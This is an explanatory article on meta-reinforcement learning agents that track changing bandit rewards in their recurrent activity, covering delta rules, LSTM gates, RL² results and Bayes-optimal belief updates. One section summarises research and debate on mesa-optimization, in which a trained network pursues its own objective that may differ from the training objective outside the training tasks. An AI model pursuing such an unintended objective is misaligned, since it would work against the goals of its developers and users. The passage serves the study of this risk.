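# Meta-reinforcement learning agents that track changing rewards in recurrent activity

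## Changing rewards and the two places where an agent can learn

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent to learn new tasks quickly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent is a program that chooses actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more reward on one task. Meta-reinforcement learning trains the agent on many related tasks, and the agent acquires a procedure for learning. One version uses a recurrent neural network, whose activity at each step feeds into its activity at the next. After training, an experimenter can fix every connection in the network and the agent will still adapt to a new task, because it learns through changes in the network's activity. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) gave an early demonstration, and in one of its tasks the rewards shifted while the agent was working. Shifting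 rewards are hard for any learner, as a simple gambling problem shows.

### A choice whose better option changes

In a two-armed bandit task, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms. Each choice, or trial, gives a reward of 1 or 0, and an arm's reward probability is its chance of giving 1. For example, the left arm might have a reward probability of 0.9 and the right arm 0.1. The agent is not given these probabilities, and after each trial it observes only the outcome of the arm it chose. A sensible agent will soon choose left on nearly every trial. Then the two probabilities swap without any signal. The next choice of left will probably give 0, but left also gave 0 on about one trial in ten before the swap, so a single 0 is not enough to show that the probabilities have changed.

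A swap of this kind, in which the better arm becomes the worse one, is called a reversal. Bandits with fixed payoffs are stationary, and bandits whose payoffs change over time are restless. The term "restless" goes back to the mathematician Peter Whittle, whom Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) quote in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* as describing objects that "continue to change state even when they are not being operated". If an agent has chosen the left arm fifty times in a row, its information about the right arm is therefore fifty trials old and may be out of date. Outcomes on the left still reveal something about the right if the arms always swap together, but if they change independently, the agent has to choose the right arm to learn whether it has changed.

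When rewards change, an agent has to keep balancing exploration (trying an arm to find out about it) and exploitation (taking the arm that looks best). In a stable task, it can explore first and then settle, as Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*. Strategies built for fixed payoffs lose track of the best arm once payoffs change, as *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) showed for a standard family of them. A website that chooses which content to show faces much the same problem when its visitors' tastes change.

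The usual score on such tasks is regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm. Write μ(a, t) for the expected reward of arm a on trial t, and μ*(t) for that of the best arm on that trial. If the agent chooses arm aₜ, its regret over T trials is

R(T) = Σₜ [ μ*(t) − μ(aₜ, t) ],  t = 1, …, T.

After the swap in the example, each choice of left adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the total regret. Researchers call this version dynamic regret because the best arm can differ from trial to trial. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) describes it as a comparison with an agent that picks the optimal arm at every step.

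No real agent can match that standard, and some fall far short even when they play as well as possible. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy describe a case in which one arm always gives a reward with probability 0.8, while the other arm's probability jumps at random to 0 or 1 before every trial. An oracle that knows each jump in advance averages 0.9 per trial, because it gets 1 on half the trials and averages 0.8 on the rest. An agent that sees only past outcomes can do no better than always choose the steady arm, which averages 0.8. Even the best possible agent therefore has an average regret of 0.1 per trial, and this never shrinks. Regret is a fair way to compare two agents on the same task, but a large regret on a restless bandit is weak evidence that an agent is bad.

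### Drifts, jumps and how often they come

*On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems* (2018) separates jumps, in which expected rewards switch to unknown values at unknown times, from drifts, in which the change from one step to the next stays below some small bound. In *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025) give the example of a bakery whose quality jumps when a new pastry chef arrives and would drift if the ingredients slowly got worse. Both could easily happen in a real bakery.

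For jumps, the hazard rate h is the probability that a change happens on any one trial. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) uses the simplest case, in which h is constant. Changes then come every 1/h trials on average (every 50 if h is 0.02), and a long stretch without a change does not make the next one more likely. Volatility is a looser and more general term for how fast or how often the payoffs change. It rises with the hazard rate on a bandit whose payoffs jump, and with the typical step size on one whose payoffs drift.

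### Why a fixed learning rate is a compromise

The simplest way to follow a changing payoff is the delta rule, which psychologists know as the Rescorla–Wagner model. The learner keeps a running estimate V of an arm's value and, after each reward r, moves it part of the way towards what just happened:

V ← V + α(r − V).

The difference r − V is the prediction error, and α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The rule can also be written as V ← (1 − α)V + αr. Applied repeatedly, it makes V a weighted average of all past rewards, in which the latest has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. The larger α is, the faster the weight on old rewards shrinks.

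A plain average gives old outcomes as much weight as recent ones. If an arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 for 100 trials and the probability then drops to 0.1, the expected average of all outcomes takes another 100 trials to fall to 0.5. If the first period had lasted 1,000 trials, it would take another 1,000.

The delta rule does much better, but α has to come from somewhere. Let the estimate start at 0.9 when the probability falls to 0.1, and let the learner go on sampling the arm. Each trial shrinks the expected distance to the new value by a factor of 1 − α, so after k trials the expected estimate is

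0.1 + 0.8(1 − α)ᵏ.

It reaches 0.5 when (1 − α)ᵏ = ½. With α = 0.1 that takes about 6.6 trials, and with α = 0.5 it takes one.

The price of the larger α is noise. Even while the payoff probability stays put, individual outcomes are 1s and 0s, and each of them jolts the estimate. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of course notes on industrial quality control, where the same formula serves to monitor production lines, derives the long-run variance of such an average as α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single observation. A reward that arrives with probability 0.9 has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which gives these figures:

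| Learning rate α | Trials until the expected estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | Standard deviation of the estimate at a steady 0.9 | Estimate after one miss, starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The last column shows how this problem affects behaviour. Suppose the agent abandons an arm once its estimate drops below 0.5. With α = 0.5, a single miss is enough, and a good arm misses on one trial in ten. With α = 0.1, it takes six misses in a row, which would happen to a good arm about once in a million tries, but the agent then keeps choosing a bad arm for several trials after every reversal.

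Khorsand and Soltani (2017), in *Optimal structure of metaplasticity for adaptive learning*, call this the adaptability–precision tradeoff and show that simple models of this type cannot avoid it. They measure adaptability by how fast the estimate approaches its final value, and precision by how sensitive the estimate is to the true probability relative to how much one outcome changes it. The product of the two does not depend on the learning rate α, so halving α doubles precision and halves adaptability.

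The choice of α sets the tradeoff, and the best choice depends on volatility. If an arm's reward probability alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 every 1,000 trials, the fixed α with the smallest average squared error is about 0.08. If it alternates every 100 trials, the best value is about 0.23. A learner that does not know how often the probability switches must also infer this from its rewards.

But even the best fixed value is wrong most of the time. α should be high right after a change, when the old outcomes are misleading, and low a while later, when the recent outcomes are all relevant and should be averaged. Wilson, Nassar and Gold illustrate this with an invented stock whose mean price jumps from $10 to $20. Before the jump, a delta rule with a low rate estimates the price accurately, but it then undervalues the stock for days. A higher rate catches up quickly but gives worse estimates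 in the calm periods. (Wilson, Nassar and colleagues' *Correction* (2018) makes only minor changes to this illustration.) A rate that rises after a jump and then decays does well in both periods. The ideal solution behaves roughly this way, by computing the probability that a change has just happened.

People seem to do something similar. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* reports that human learning rates vary from one observation to the next in response to single changes. A learner could adjust in this way without using a higher average rate throughout a volatile block of trials, and vice versa. Experiments on block averages don't consistently match the theory. According to *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, some find higher rates under higher volatility and others find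 the opposite.

### Weights and hidden state

The delta rule specifies what to update. It leaves open where in a neural network the updated quantity lives, and there are two candidates.

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, its weight, and each unit computes its activity from the weighted sum of its inputs. In a recurrent network some of those inputs are the units' own activities from the step before. In the basic form,

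hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b).

Here xₜ is the input on step t, f is a fixed function that squashes the sum into a limited range, and W, U and b contain the weights (strictly, b holds offsets, but training treats them the same way). The vector hₜ is the hidden state, the pattern of activity across the recurrent units. In a bandit task, the input includes the agent's previous action and the reward that followed it, and another set of weights turns hₜ into probabilities for the next choice. Running the network changes the hidden state on every step, while the weights change only if a training algorithm changes them.

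An ordinary agent adapts to a changed reward by changing its weights. As it gathers experience, a training algorithm works out which small adjustments would have made the rewarded choices more likely and moves the weights slightly in that direction. After a reversal, the algorithm has to move them back. This works, but slowly. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) note that in a toy task of finding an unknown goal on a circle, a standard algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn a single goal. If the training algorithm stops and the network has no memory, the agent stops adapting. Faced with the same two arms, it will choose left with the same probability on every later trial, even if the reward for choosing left changes.

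The alternative is to let the weights stand still and have the activity do the updating. A network with a single unit is enough to show that this is possible. Take the two arms that always swap together, and give the unit an input e that equals 1 when the last outcome favoured left (a win on the left or a miss on the right) and 0 when it favoured right. Set the weight from the unit to itself at 0.9 and the weight on the input at 0.1, and leave out the squashing curve. The activity then follows

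h ← 0.9h + 0.1e,

which is the delta rule with α = 0.1. If the agent chooses left whenever h is above 0.5, it will track reversals indefinitely, and neither weight ever moves. The estimate of the left arm's value is the unit's activity. The learning rate is built into the weights.

This one-unit agent has a fixed α, so it faces the full compromise described above. In a larger network, where many units interact through nonlinear functions, the effect of a reward on the hidden state can depend on that state's current value. A miss after a long run of wins could then shift the activity by a different amount than a miss during a stretch of mixed wins and misses. Training may not find weights with this property. Researchers who look for it often fit a delta rule to the agent's choices and report the best-fitting α as its effective learning rate. That number describes the agent's behaviour and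 may not correspond to any single quantity inside the network.

Wang and colleagues' experiments strictly separate learning in the weights from learning in the recurrent activity. Each episode is a run on one sampled task, and the hidden state resets to its starting value when the episode begins. During testing, the weights stay frozen while the activity keeps changing with the input. The agent loses what it has learned about the current arms at the next reset, so anything it keeps, including any general habit of watching for reversals, must be in the weights. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the slow shaping of the weights the outer loop and the fast learning in the activity the inner loop, and adds that the two can have very different properties.

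Beck and colleagues identify two drawbacks of training an agent to learn quickly. The training takes far more data than learning one task would, and because it fits the learning procedure to the training tasks, the procedure may generalise less well to others. The first drawback raises the question of how learning in the recurrent activity arises at all, when the training algorithm adjusts only the weights and nobody writes an update rule for the activity. The second raises the question of how well this learning works when rewards change in ways they never did in the training tasks.

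## How training puts a fast learner into recurrent activity

The outer loop adjusts the weights using only reward, and it produces a network that learns in its activity because of how the experimenter arranges the tasks. Each episode presents a new task, and the same weights must work for all of them. The agent's score includes all the reward it earns in an episode, even before it has identified the task. The weights that earn the most therefore make the network's activity respond to differences between tasks.

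### The outer loop, step by step

Wang and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network built to hold information over many steps. For their simplest experiment they gave it 48 hidden units and two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities stayed fixed within an episode. A training episode went like this:

1. A program draws a task, here two reward probabilities picked independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.
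2. The hidden state resets to its starting value.
3. The network receives its last action, the reward that followed it and the trial number. These inputs change the hidden state.
4. The network turns the new hidden state into a probability for each arm. The program draws a choice from these probabilities and pays out a 1 or a 0.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the agent has made 100 choices.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the weights, and the next episode starts with a new task.

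Steps 3 to 5 are the inner loop, and the whole cycle is the outer loop. After 20,000 episodes, Wang and colleagues froze the weights by setting the training algorithm's learning rate to zero, then ran 300 more episodes on newly drawn bandits.

For step 6 they used advantage actor-critic. It is a policy-gradient method, which means that it changes the weights directly so as to make profitable choices more likely. The network has a second output, vₜ, which predicts the reward still to come. Once the episode is over, the algorithm can compute the reward Rₜ that actually followed each choice, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The difference Rₜ − vₜ, called the advantage, is positive if things went better than predicted. The weights θ then move in proportion to

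Σₜ (Rₜ − vₜ) ∇θ log π(aₜ | hₜ),

where π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the arm it chose, and ∇θ gives the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest. Further terms push vₜ towards Rₜ and, early in training, favour varied choices so that the agent doesn't settle on one arm too soon.

The activity hₜ depends on the activity one trial earlier, and so on back to the start of the episode. In this experiment, the algorithm traced this dependence through all 100 trials. If a choice on trial 60 went well, the algorithm could adjust the weights that had shaped the network's response to a reward on trial 12. Training can therefore shape how the activity updates without anyone writing down the update rule.

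Over many episodes, these adjustments push up the expected return over the task distribution:

J(θ) = E_{m∼D} [ E_{θ,m} [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T ] ].

D is the training distribution, m is a task drawn from it, T is the number of trials and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Averaging over m forces the agent to adapt. Suppose D contains two equally likely tasks. In one, the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the right with probability 0.1; in the other, these probabilities are swapped. A policy that ignores its rewards averages 0.5 per trial. A policy that repeats a choice after a win and switches after a miss picks the better arm on 90% of trials after the first, so it averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on those trials. It needs only the latest outcome, which is among its inputs. To get closer to the maximum of 0.9, an agent has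 to combine the outcomes of several trials, which it can store only in its hidden state.

### What survives a boundary, and where the change has to fall

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, developed nearly the same method at the same time. The name is short for reinforcement learning that learns a reinforcement learning algorithm. They paid particular attention to tasks that have endings of their own, such as a maze in which each attempt ends when the agent reaches a target. Their program draws a maze and lets the agent attempt it several times. When an attempt ends, the network receives a termination flag along with its usual inputs (the observation, the last action and the last reward), and its hidden state passes on to the next attempt. The hidden state resets only when the program draws a new maze. (Duan and colleagues call one attempt an "episode" and the whole series a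 "trial".)

The objective is the total discounted reward over the series of attempts, so an agent can benefit from exploring on the first attempt and remembering what it found. In small mazes, the average length of a successful path fell from 52.4 steps on the first attempt to 39.1 on the second. Training had allowed only two attempts per maze, and when Duan and colleagues let the agent go on to a fifth, the average stayed between 42.6 and 43.9 steps. The agent sometimes lost track of the target and explored again. These figures come from their best training run, and performance varied greatly with the random initial weights.

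The reset also determines whether an agent can learn to track changes. If the better arm changes only between episodes, every change coincides with a fresh hidden state, so the agent never has to revise an estimate that used to be right. Training will then favour agents that settle on one arm and keep choosing it for the rest of the episode.

In the two-task example, an agent that weighs the evidence perfectly multiplies its odds in favour of "left is better" by 9 after each win on the left, and divides them by 9 after each miss. When left is the good arm, wins outnumber misses by 0.8 per trial on average, so after 50 trials the odds are around 9⁴⁰ to 1. This confidence is justified if the arms can't swap during an episode. But if they swap at that point, the lead shrinks by 0.8 per trial on average, and the agent needs about another 50 trials to stop favouring the left arm. It is still the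 best possible agent for its training distribution. Training would not have taught it to switch sooner, because no training episode contained a swap.

Once swaps happen within training episodes, the agent loses reward over those 50 trials, and the algorithm favours weights that discard old evidence. The change has to happen before the hidden state is reset. Moving the target between two attempts at the same maze would have trained Duan and colleagues' agent to learn that targets move, whereas drawing a new maze and resetting the hidden state does not.

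### A gate that can act as a learning rate

An LSTM is well suited to this kind of tracking. Alongside its activity, each unit holds a number called the cell state, c, which also carries over from step to step and counts as part of the hidden state. It updates as

cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ.

Here gₜ is the new content the unit computes from the current input and the previous activity. The forget gate fₜ and the input gate iₜ, both between 0 and 1, set how much of the old value stays and how much of the new content is added. A third gate controls how much of the cell state appears in the unit's activity.

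Now set f = 1 − α, i = α and g = r:

cₜ = (1 − α)cₜ₋₁ + αrₜ.

This is the delta rule, with the cell state as the running estimate and the input gate as the learning rate. (In a standard LSTM, g passes through a squashing function and stays below 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, this only changes the scale on which c represents the value.)

The gates don't have to stay constant. The network computes them afresh on every trial through the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so the learning rate can change while the weights stay frozen. Suppose the activity m of another unit counts the misses on the last few trials, and the weights give

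i = σ(−2.94 + 0.98m) and f = σ(2.94 − 0.98m).

The two gates always add up to 1, because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). The learning rate is 0.05 with no recent misses, 0.12 after one, 0.27 after two and 0.5 after three. A first miss would lower an estimate of 0.9 only to 0.855, and a fourth in a row would halve the remaining estimate. The gates can also depend on the last action. When the agent has just chosen the right arm, a unit that tracks the left arm can close its input gate and keep its forget gate near 1, so that each estimate changes only with its own arm's outcomes.

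Duan and colleagues used a related design, the gated recurrent unit, in which a single gate z controls both how much old activity the unit keeps and how much new content it adds. The updated activity is (1 − z) times the old activity plus z times the new content. This update has the form of the delta rule even before training, whatever the weights are.

So the network can represent a learner with a variable learning rate, but training might not produce one. In Wang and colleagues' restless bandit experiment, the effective learning rate was higher in more volatile episodes, which suggests that training produced something with a similar effect.

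### Results on bandits that never change

On the fixed bandits, Wang and colleagues compared the frozen network with three hand-designed bandit algorithms. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's estimated value, larger for arms it has tried less, and picks the arm with the highest total. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's value, draws a random value from each and picks the arm with the highest draw. The Gittins index gives each arm a number that includes the exact value of the information gained by trying it. Picking the arm with the largest index is optimal for independent, unchanging arms if the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate and never has to stop. The network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher than the Gittins index.

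These results come from the best 5 of 100 training runs with randomly chosen settings. Wang and colleagues chose the five by their performance on half of the 300 test episodes and reported regret on the other half, so luck in the first half would not improve the reported scores. The results are good evidence of what this kind of training can produce, but they only weakly indicate how reliably it does so.

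They also removed the reward from the network's inputs and kept the others. Performance necessarily fell to chance, because without rewards the network has no information to distinguish one bandit from another, and any sequence of choices averages 0.5 per trial. An oracle would average two thirds, the expected value of the larger of two uniform random numbers, so chance amounts to a regret of about 17 over 100 trials. The test confirms that the agent learns about a bandit through the reward input, but it doesn't show what the network does with that input.

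Duan and colleagues varied the number of arms and the number of choices. They averaged the total reward over 1,000 bandits in each setting, and some of their results were:

| Choices | Arms | Gittins index | Thompson sampling | UCB | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 463.7 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

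RL² can beat the Gittins index in short episodes because the index is optimal only for an endless run of choices, and because Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. In the largest problem, with 50 arms and 500 choices, RL² does clearly worse than the index. To find out why, they trained the same network to imitate the index's choices, and it then performed as well as the index. The network could therefore implement a better learner than the one reinforcement learning had produced, so the shortfall came from the outer loop.

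A learned procedure can also do better than general-purpose algorithms by exploiting regularities in its training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained agents on bandits whose two reward probabilities always added up to 1, so each arm's outcomes also gave information about the other arm. On these bandits, the agents performed nearly as well as the Gittins index and better than agents trained on independent arms, but they did worse when the arms were independent.

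In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent had five choices among eleven arms. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the eleventh gave at most 1, but the size of its reward revealed which arm gave 5. The eleventh arm gave 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for one of the others picked at random. But trying it first brings an expected total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, while going through the other arms until the good one turns up brings about 11. The trained agent tried the eleventh arm first and then chose the arm it revealed. Wang and colleagues had made this easier by presenting each possible reward as a separate input. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, removed these separate inputs and found that an RL² agent struggled, while an agent that also learned to predict its next observation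 and reward found the optimal strategy.

### A second learning algorithm, or a policy with a memory

Researchers disagree about how to describe what these agents have learned. Wang and colleagues write that the recurrent dynamics implement a second reinforcement learning procedure, separate from the one that trained the weights and possibly very different from it. The informative-arm experiment supports this description, because actor-critic training explores by varying choices at random, while the learned procedure explores by going straight to the informative arm.

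Wang and colleagues found a more surprising difference in the two-step task from neuroscience. One action usually leads to the first of two states, and the other action usually leads to the second. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent takes an action, ends up in the state that this action rarely leads to, and gets a reward. A model-free learner, which simply strengthens rewarded actions, will tend to repeat the action. A model-based learner, which uses knowledge of where actions lead, will switch to the other one. The trained agent switched, although its training algorithm was model-free. Wang and colleagues suspect that it did so without planning. If its recurrent activity records which state is currently more likely to give a reward, the agent only needs a fixed habit of responding to that record.

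Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, describe these agents in more modest terms. They treat the whole family of tasks as one partially observable Markov decision process, an environment whose state the agent sees only in part. The hidden part includes the identity of the current task. A good policy therefore has to depend on past observations, and the ideal summary of them is a belief state, the probability of each possible hidden state given everything observed so far. On this view, the recurrent part of the network estimates the hidden state and the output layer acts on the estimate. Duan and colleagues had already pointed out that their set-up amounts to such a problem, and traced the idea to control theory in 1960.

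To test their description, Alver and Precup built a second agent, called RL¹. They wiped its hidden state after every choice, but from the second choice on they told it which task it was in. On a bandit where one of two arms always paid 1 and the other always paid 0, RL¹ and an ordinary RL² agent behaved alike. Both guessed on the first of ten choices and were right from then on, for an average total reward of 9.5. They also behaved alike in a task where they had to find a goal at one end of a corridor. Alver and Precup conclude that the activity of the RL² agent serves as a belief state about the task.

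The experiments are too easy to support much of this. With two tasks and no randomness, a single outcome reveals the task, so the agent only needs to remember one bit. A rule that repeats a rewarded choice and switches after an unrewarded one would also score 9.5. The result fits a belief state, but the agent could be storing either graded probabilities or just which arm gave the reward.

Theory and harder comparisons provide better support. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) argues that the outer loop, by averaging over sampled tasks, approximates an average over hypotheses about the task. A network that fully optimises this objective will act as an ideal statistical reasoner would, and its memory will hold all the past information that matters for the decision. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this on fixed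 bandits and prediction tasks whose optimal solutions they could compute. The trained networks earned rewards almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones.

Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the internal states matched. They looked for a translation from each agent's states into the other's that preserved both the outputs and the transitions between states. The translation worked well from the network to the ideal agent and less well in the other direction. They think this is because the network keeps distinctions that it doesn't need. An ideal predictor of coin flips is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, since both contain two heads and one tail, but the network may end up in a different state after each. Kuo and colleagues, whose tasks included bandits with changing payoffs, also found that standard agents could act optimally without forming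 the compact belief state. Alver and Precup's account therefore describes the agents' behaviour more accurately than the contents of their memory.

The two descriptions are compatible. Updating a belief about which arm gives rewards is a form of learning, and a policy that does this from its rewards is a reinforcement learning algorithm in an ordinary sense. The partially observed view mostly makes this learning less surprising. If the best policy must depend on past rewards, and training finds good policies, then something that looks like learning should appear in the recurrent activity.

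### Adaptation, search and an objective of its own

Some AI safety researchers worry about what happens when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. When a training algorithm (the base optimizer) produces such a network, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective may match the training objective on the training tasks but differ from it elsewhere, and the network could then competently pursue something nobody intended.

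The definition depends on what happens inside a system, so good results aren't enough to meet it. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't optimizing anything, though the person who designed it was. A recurrent agent can likewise adapt without searching. The one-unit agent that follows the delta rule tracks reversals, but it never compares plans or consults a goal.

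Nevertheless, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the work of Wang, Duan and their co-authors "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". These agents have two features that they expect to favour internal search. One is memory, which lets a network build on earlier computations. The other is a wide variety of tasks, and for this they offer a simple model. Let P be the total optimization effort that goes into training, N the number of tasks that each need a different policy, and x the effort that the trained network itself can put into each task. Producing a network capable of x uses up f(x) of the training effort, and the rest is spread over all N tasks. Each task then benefits from

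(P − f(x))/N + x.

This is greatest where f′(x) = N, as long as training effort remains to be spent. At that point, a little more internal effort takes N times as much training effort. With more tasks, it is therefore better to move more of the work into the network. For bandits, though, the model gives little reason to expect search, because it is based on the assumption that every task needs its own policy, while a short rule for following the rewards works on all bandit tasks. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about tic-tac-toe, which a few simple rules can solve perfectly.

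The question drew debate on the forum LessWrong after Adam Scholl (2020), in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, summarised an interview with Botvinick, a co-author of Wang's and then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind. Botvinick said his group had started with one learning algorithm and seen another emerge from it. This seemed to require only a network with memory, reinforcement learning of its weights, and a series of related tasks. The group had since proposed that the prefrontal cortex works this way. Scholl called the account "a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization" and took it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce such systems.

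Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the result followed from basic theory. He argued that an agent that doesn't know which arm is best has to use its past rewards, and that reinforcement learning tends to find near-optimal policies, so nobody should change their mind about anything when it finds this one. He did not object to the phrase "learning algorithm" or to the claim that the learning takes place in the activity. He objected that readers were treating the result as evidence that networks come to contain search algorithms, when the experiments had only measured behaviour. Evan Hubinger agreed that the result was not evidence about the network's internal structure.

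Scholl replied that experienced researchers had apparently been surprised, and that he found it hard to see how an agent could reliably solve new mazes without doing something one could reasonably call search. Shah answered that if "search" is defined that broadly, it applies to any system that learns quickly, so no experiment can make it more or less likely that such a system searches. Another commenter suggested that a crude rule, such as usually picking the option that had given the best rewards over the last ten steps, might explain the behaviour. The reply was that these networks seem to learn the statistics an ideal reasoner would use, and Mikulik and colleagues' results support this for fixed bandits. But keeping good statistics and acting on them doesn't require search either. Scholl later added a note to his post that Shah and Hubinger disagreed with him.

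Shah is right that adaptation alone isn't evidence of search. But his argument doesn't convincingly show that the experiments are uninformative, because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the policy that theory recommends. With 50 arms and 500 choices, it missed a better policy that the same network could implement. In Kuo and colleagues' version of the informative-arm task, it struggled to find the optimal policy.

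The claim that these agents adapt is secure, because they use their rewards to make better choices while their weights are frozen. Neither low regret nor the right answers on the two-step task can show whether any of them searches, because that depends on their internal computation.

Showing that such an agent has an objective of its own is harder still. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which a system actually uses in its search, from the behavioural objective, which an observer could infer from its choices. During training, the network receives as its reward the same number that the training algorithm uses to score it. After freezing the weights, an experimenter could separate the two by scoring the agent on one arm while feeding it the outcomes of the other. A well-trained agent would probably choose according to the number it receives and lose the reward it is supposed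 to earn. That result would be evidence about its behavioural objective, but it would not establish a mesa-objective, because the one-unit agent would fail in the same way and has no representation of a goal.

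## What the best possible tracker of hidden changes computes

In a simple example with two arms, one is good and the other is bad. The good arm gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the bad one with probability 0.2. Between trials, the arms swap roles with probability h, the hazard rate. An agent that knows these probabilities but can't see the swaps only has to work out which arm is good now. It can summarize everything useful in its history with a single number b, its belief state, which is the probability that the left arm is good. The best possible agent updates b in two steps after each trial.

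### Weigh the outcome, then allow for a swap

The first step applies Bayes' rule to the new outcome. If the agent chose left and got a reward, the belief becomes

b⁺ = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)).

After a miss, 0.8 and 0.2 swap. A win on the left multiplies the odds, b/(1 − b), by 4, and a miss on the left divides them by 4. A win on the right has the same effect as a miss on the left because the arms are always opposites.

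The second step allows for a swap before the next trial:

b′ = (1 − h)b⁺ + h(1 − b⁺).

The left arm will be good if it was good and stayed that way, or if it was bad and the arms swapped. This step always moves the belief towards 0.5. Together, the two steps are a special case of Alver and Precup's formula for partly hidden environments. That formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways the environment could have reached each hidden state.

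Both arms are equally informative in this task, so the agent never needs to explore. It chooses left whenever its belief b is above 0.5.

Suppose the agent has had a long run of rewards on the left. Without the second step, each reward would multiply the odds by 4 and the agent's confidence would grow without limit. With it, b settles at the value where the two steps cancel out. This is 0.9345 for h = 0.05 and 0.9987 for h = 0.001. Now the left arm starts to miss. For h = 0.05, the first miss gives

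b⁺ = (0.2 × 0.9345) / (0.2 × 0.9345 + 0.8 × 0.0655) = 0.781,

b′ = 0.95 × 0.781 + 0.05 × 0.219 = 0.753.

The second miss takes b to 0.439, which is below 0.5, so the agent should switch. With h = 0.001, it should wait for five misses:

| Misses in a row on the left | b if h = 0.05 | Implied learning rate | b if h = 0.001 | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.935 | – | 0.999 | – |
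| 1 | 0.753 | 0.14 | 0.994 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.439 | 0.29 | 0.974 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.31 | 0.904 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.102 | 0.18 | 0.701 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.06 | 0.370 | 0.32 |

(The rows after the switching point show what would happen if the agent kept choosing left.)

The second hazard rate is 50 times lower, but it takes only three more misses to justify a switch. For small h, the odds after a long run of rewards level off at about 0.75/h, which is 750 for h = 0.001. Each miss divides the odds by roughly 4, so four misses leave them at a little over 2 and the fifth takes them below 1. For an agent trained without swaps, h is effectively 0, so the odds never level off.

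### A learning rate that changes from trial to trial

Given the belief b, the expected reward for the left arm is V = 0.2 + 0.6b. Each learning rate in the table is the α with which the delta rule would have changed V by the same amount as the two steps did. These are effective learning rates, since the two steps don't use α.

No single α fits all of these updates. With h = 0.001, the implied rate is 0.004 for the first miss, which the agent attributes almost entirely to chance, and 0.32 for the fifth. With h = 0.05, the rate rises to 0.31 and then falls as the agent becomes confident that the left arm is bad. After a long run of rewards, another reward has a rate of zero because b is already at its maximum. An outcome therefore has little effect when it agrees with a confident belief and a large effect when the agent is unsure.

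If the agent doesn't know h, it has to infer h from the same outcomes. It can keep a separate belief for each candidate hazard rate, update each belief in the usual two steps, and weight each candidate by how well it has predicted the outcomes so far. The overall b is the weighted average of these beliefs.

Suppose the swap rate can only be 0.05 or 0.001, and both are equally likely when the misses begin. The first two misses have probabilities of 0.24 and 0.35 under the higher rate, and 0.20 each under the lower one. After two misses, the higher rate has a weight of 0.67 and the overall b is 0.62, so the agent stays with the left arm. After the third miss, the weight is 0.84 and b is 0.31, so it switches. The three misses make it likely both that the arms have swapped and that swaps are common. The agent will therefore switch faster next time, unless a long stretch without swaps first shifts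 the weight back to the lower rate.

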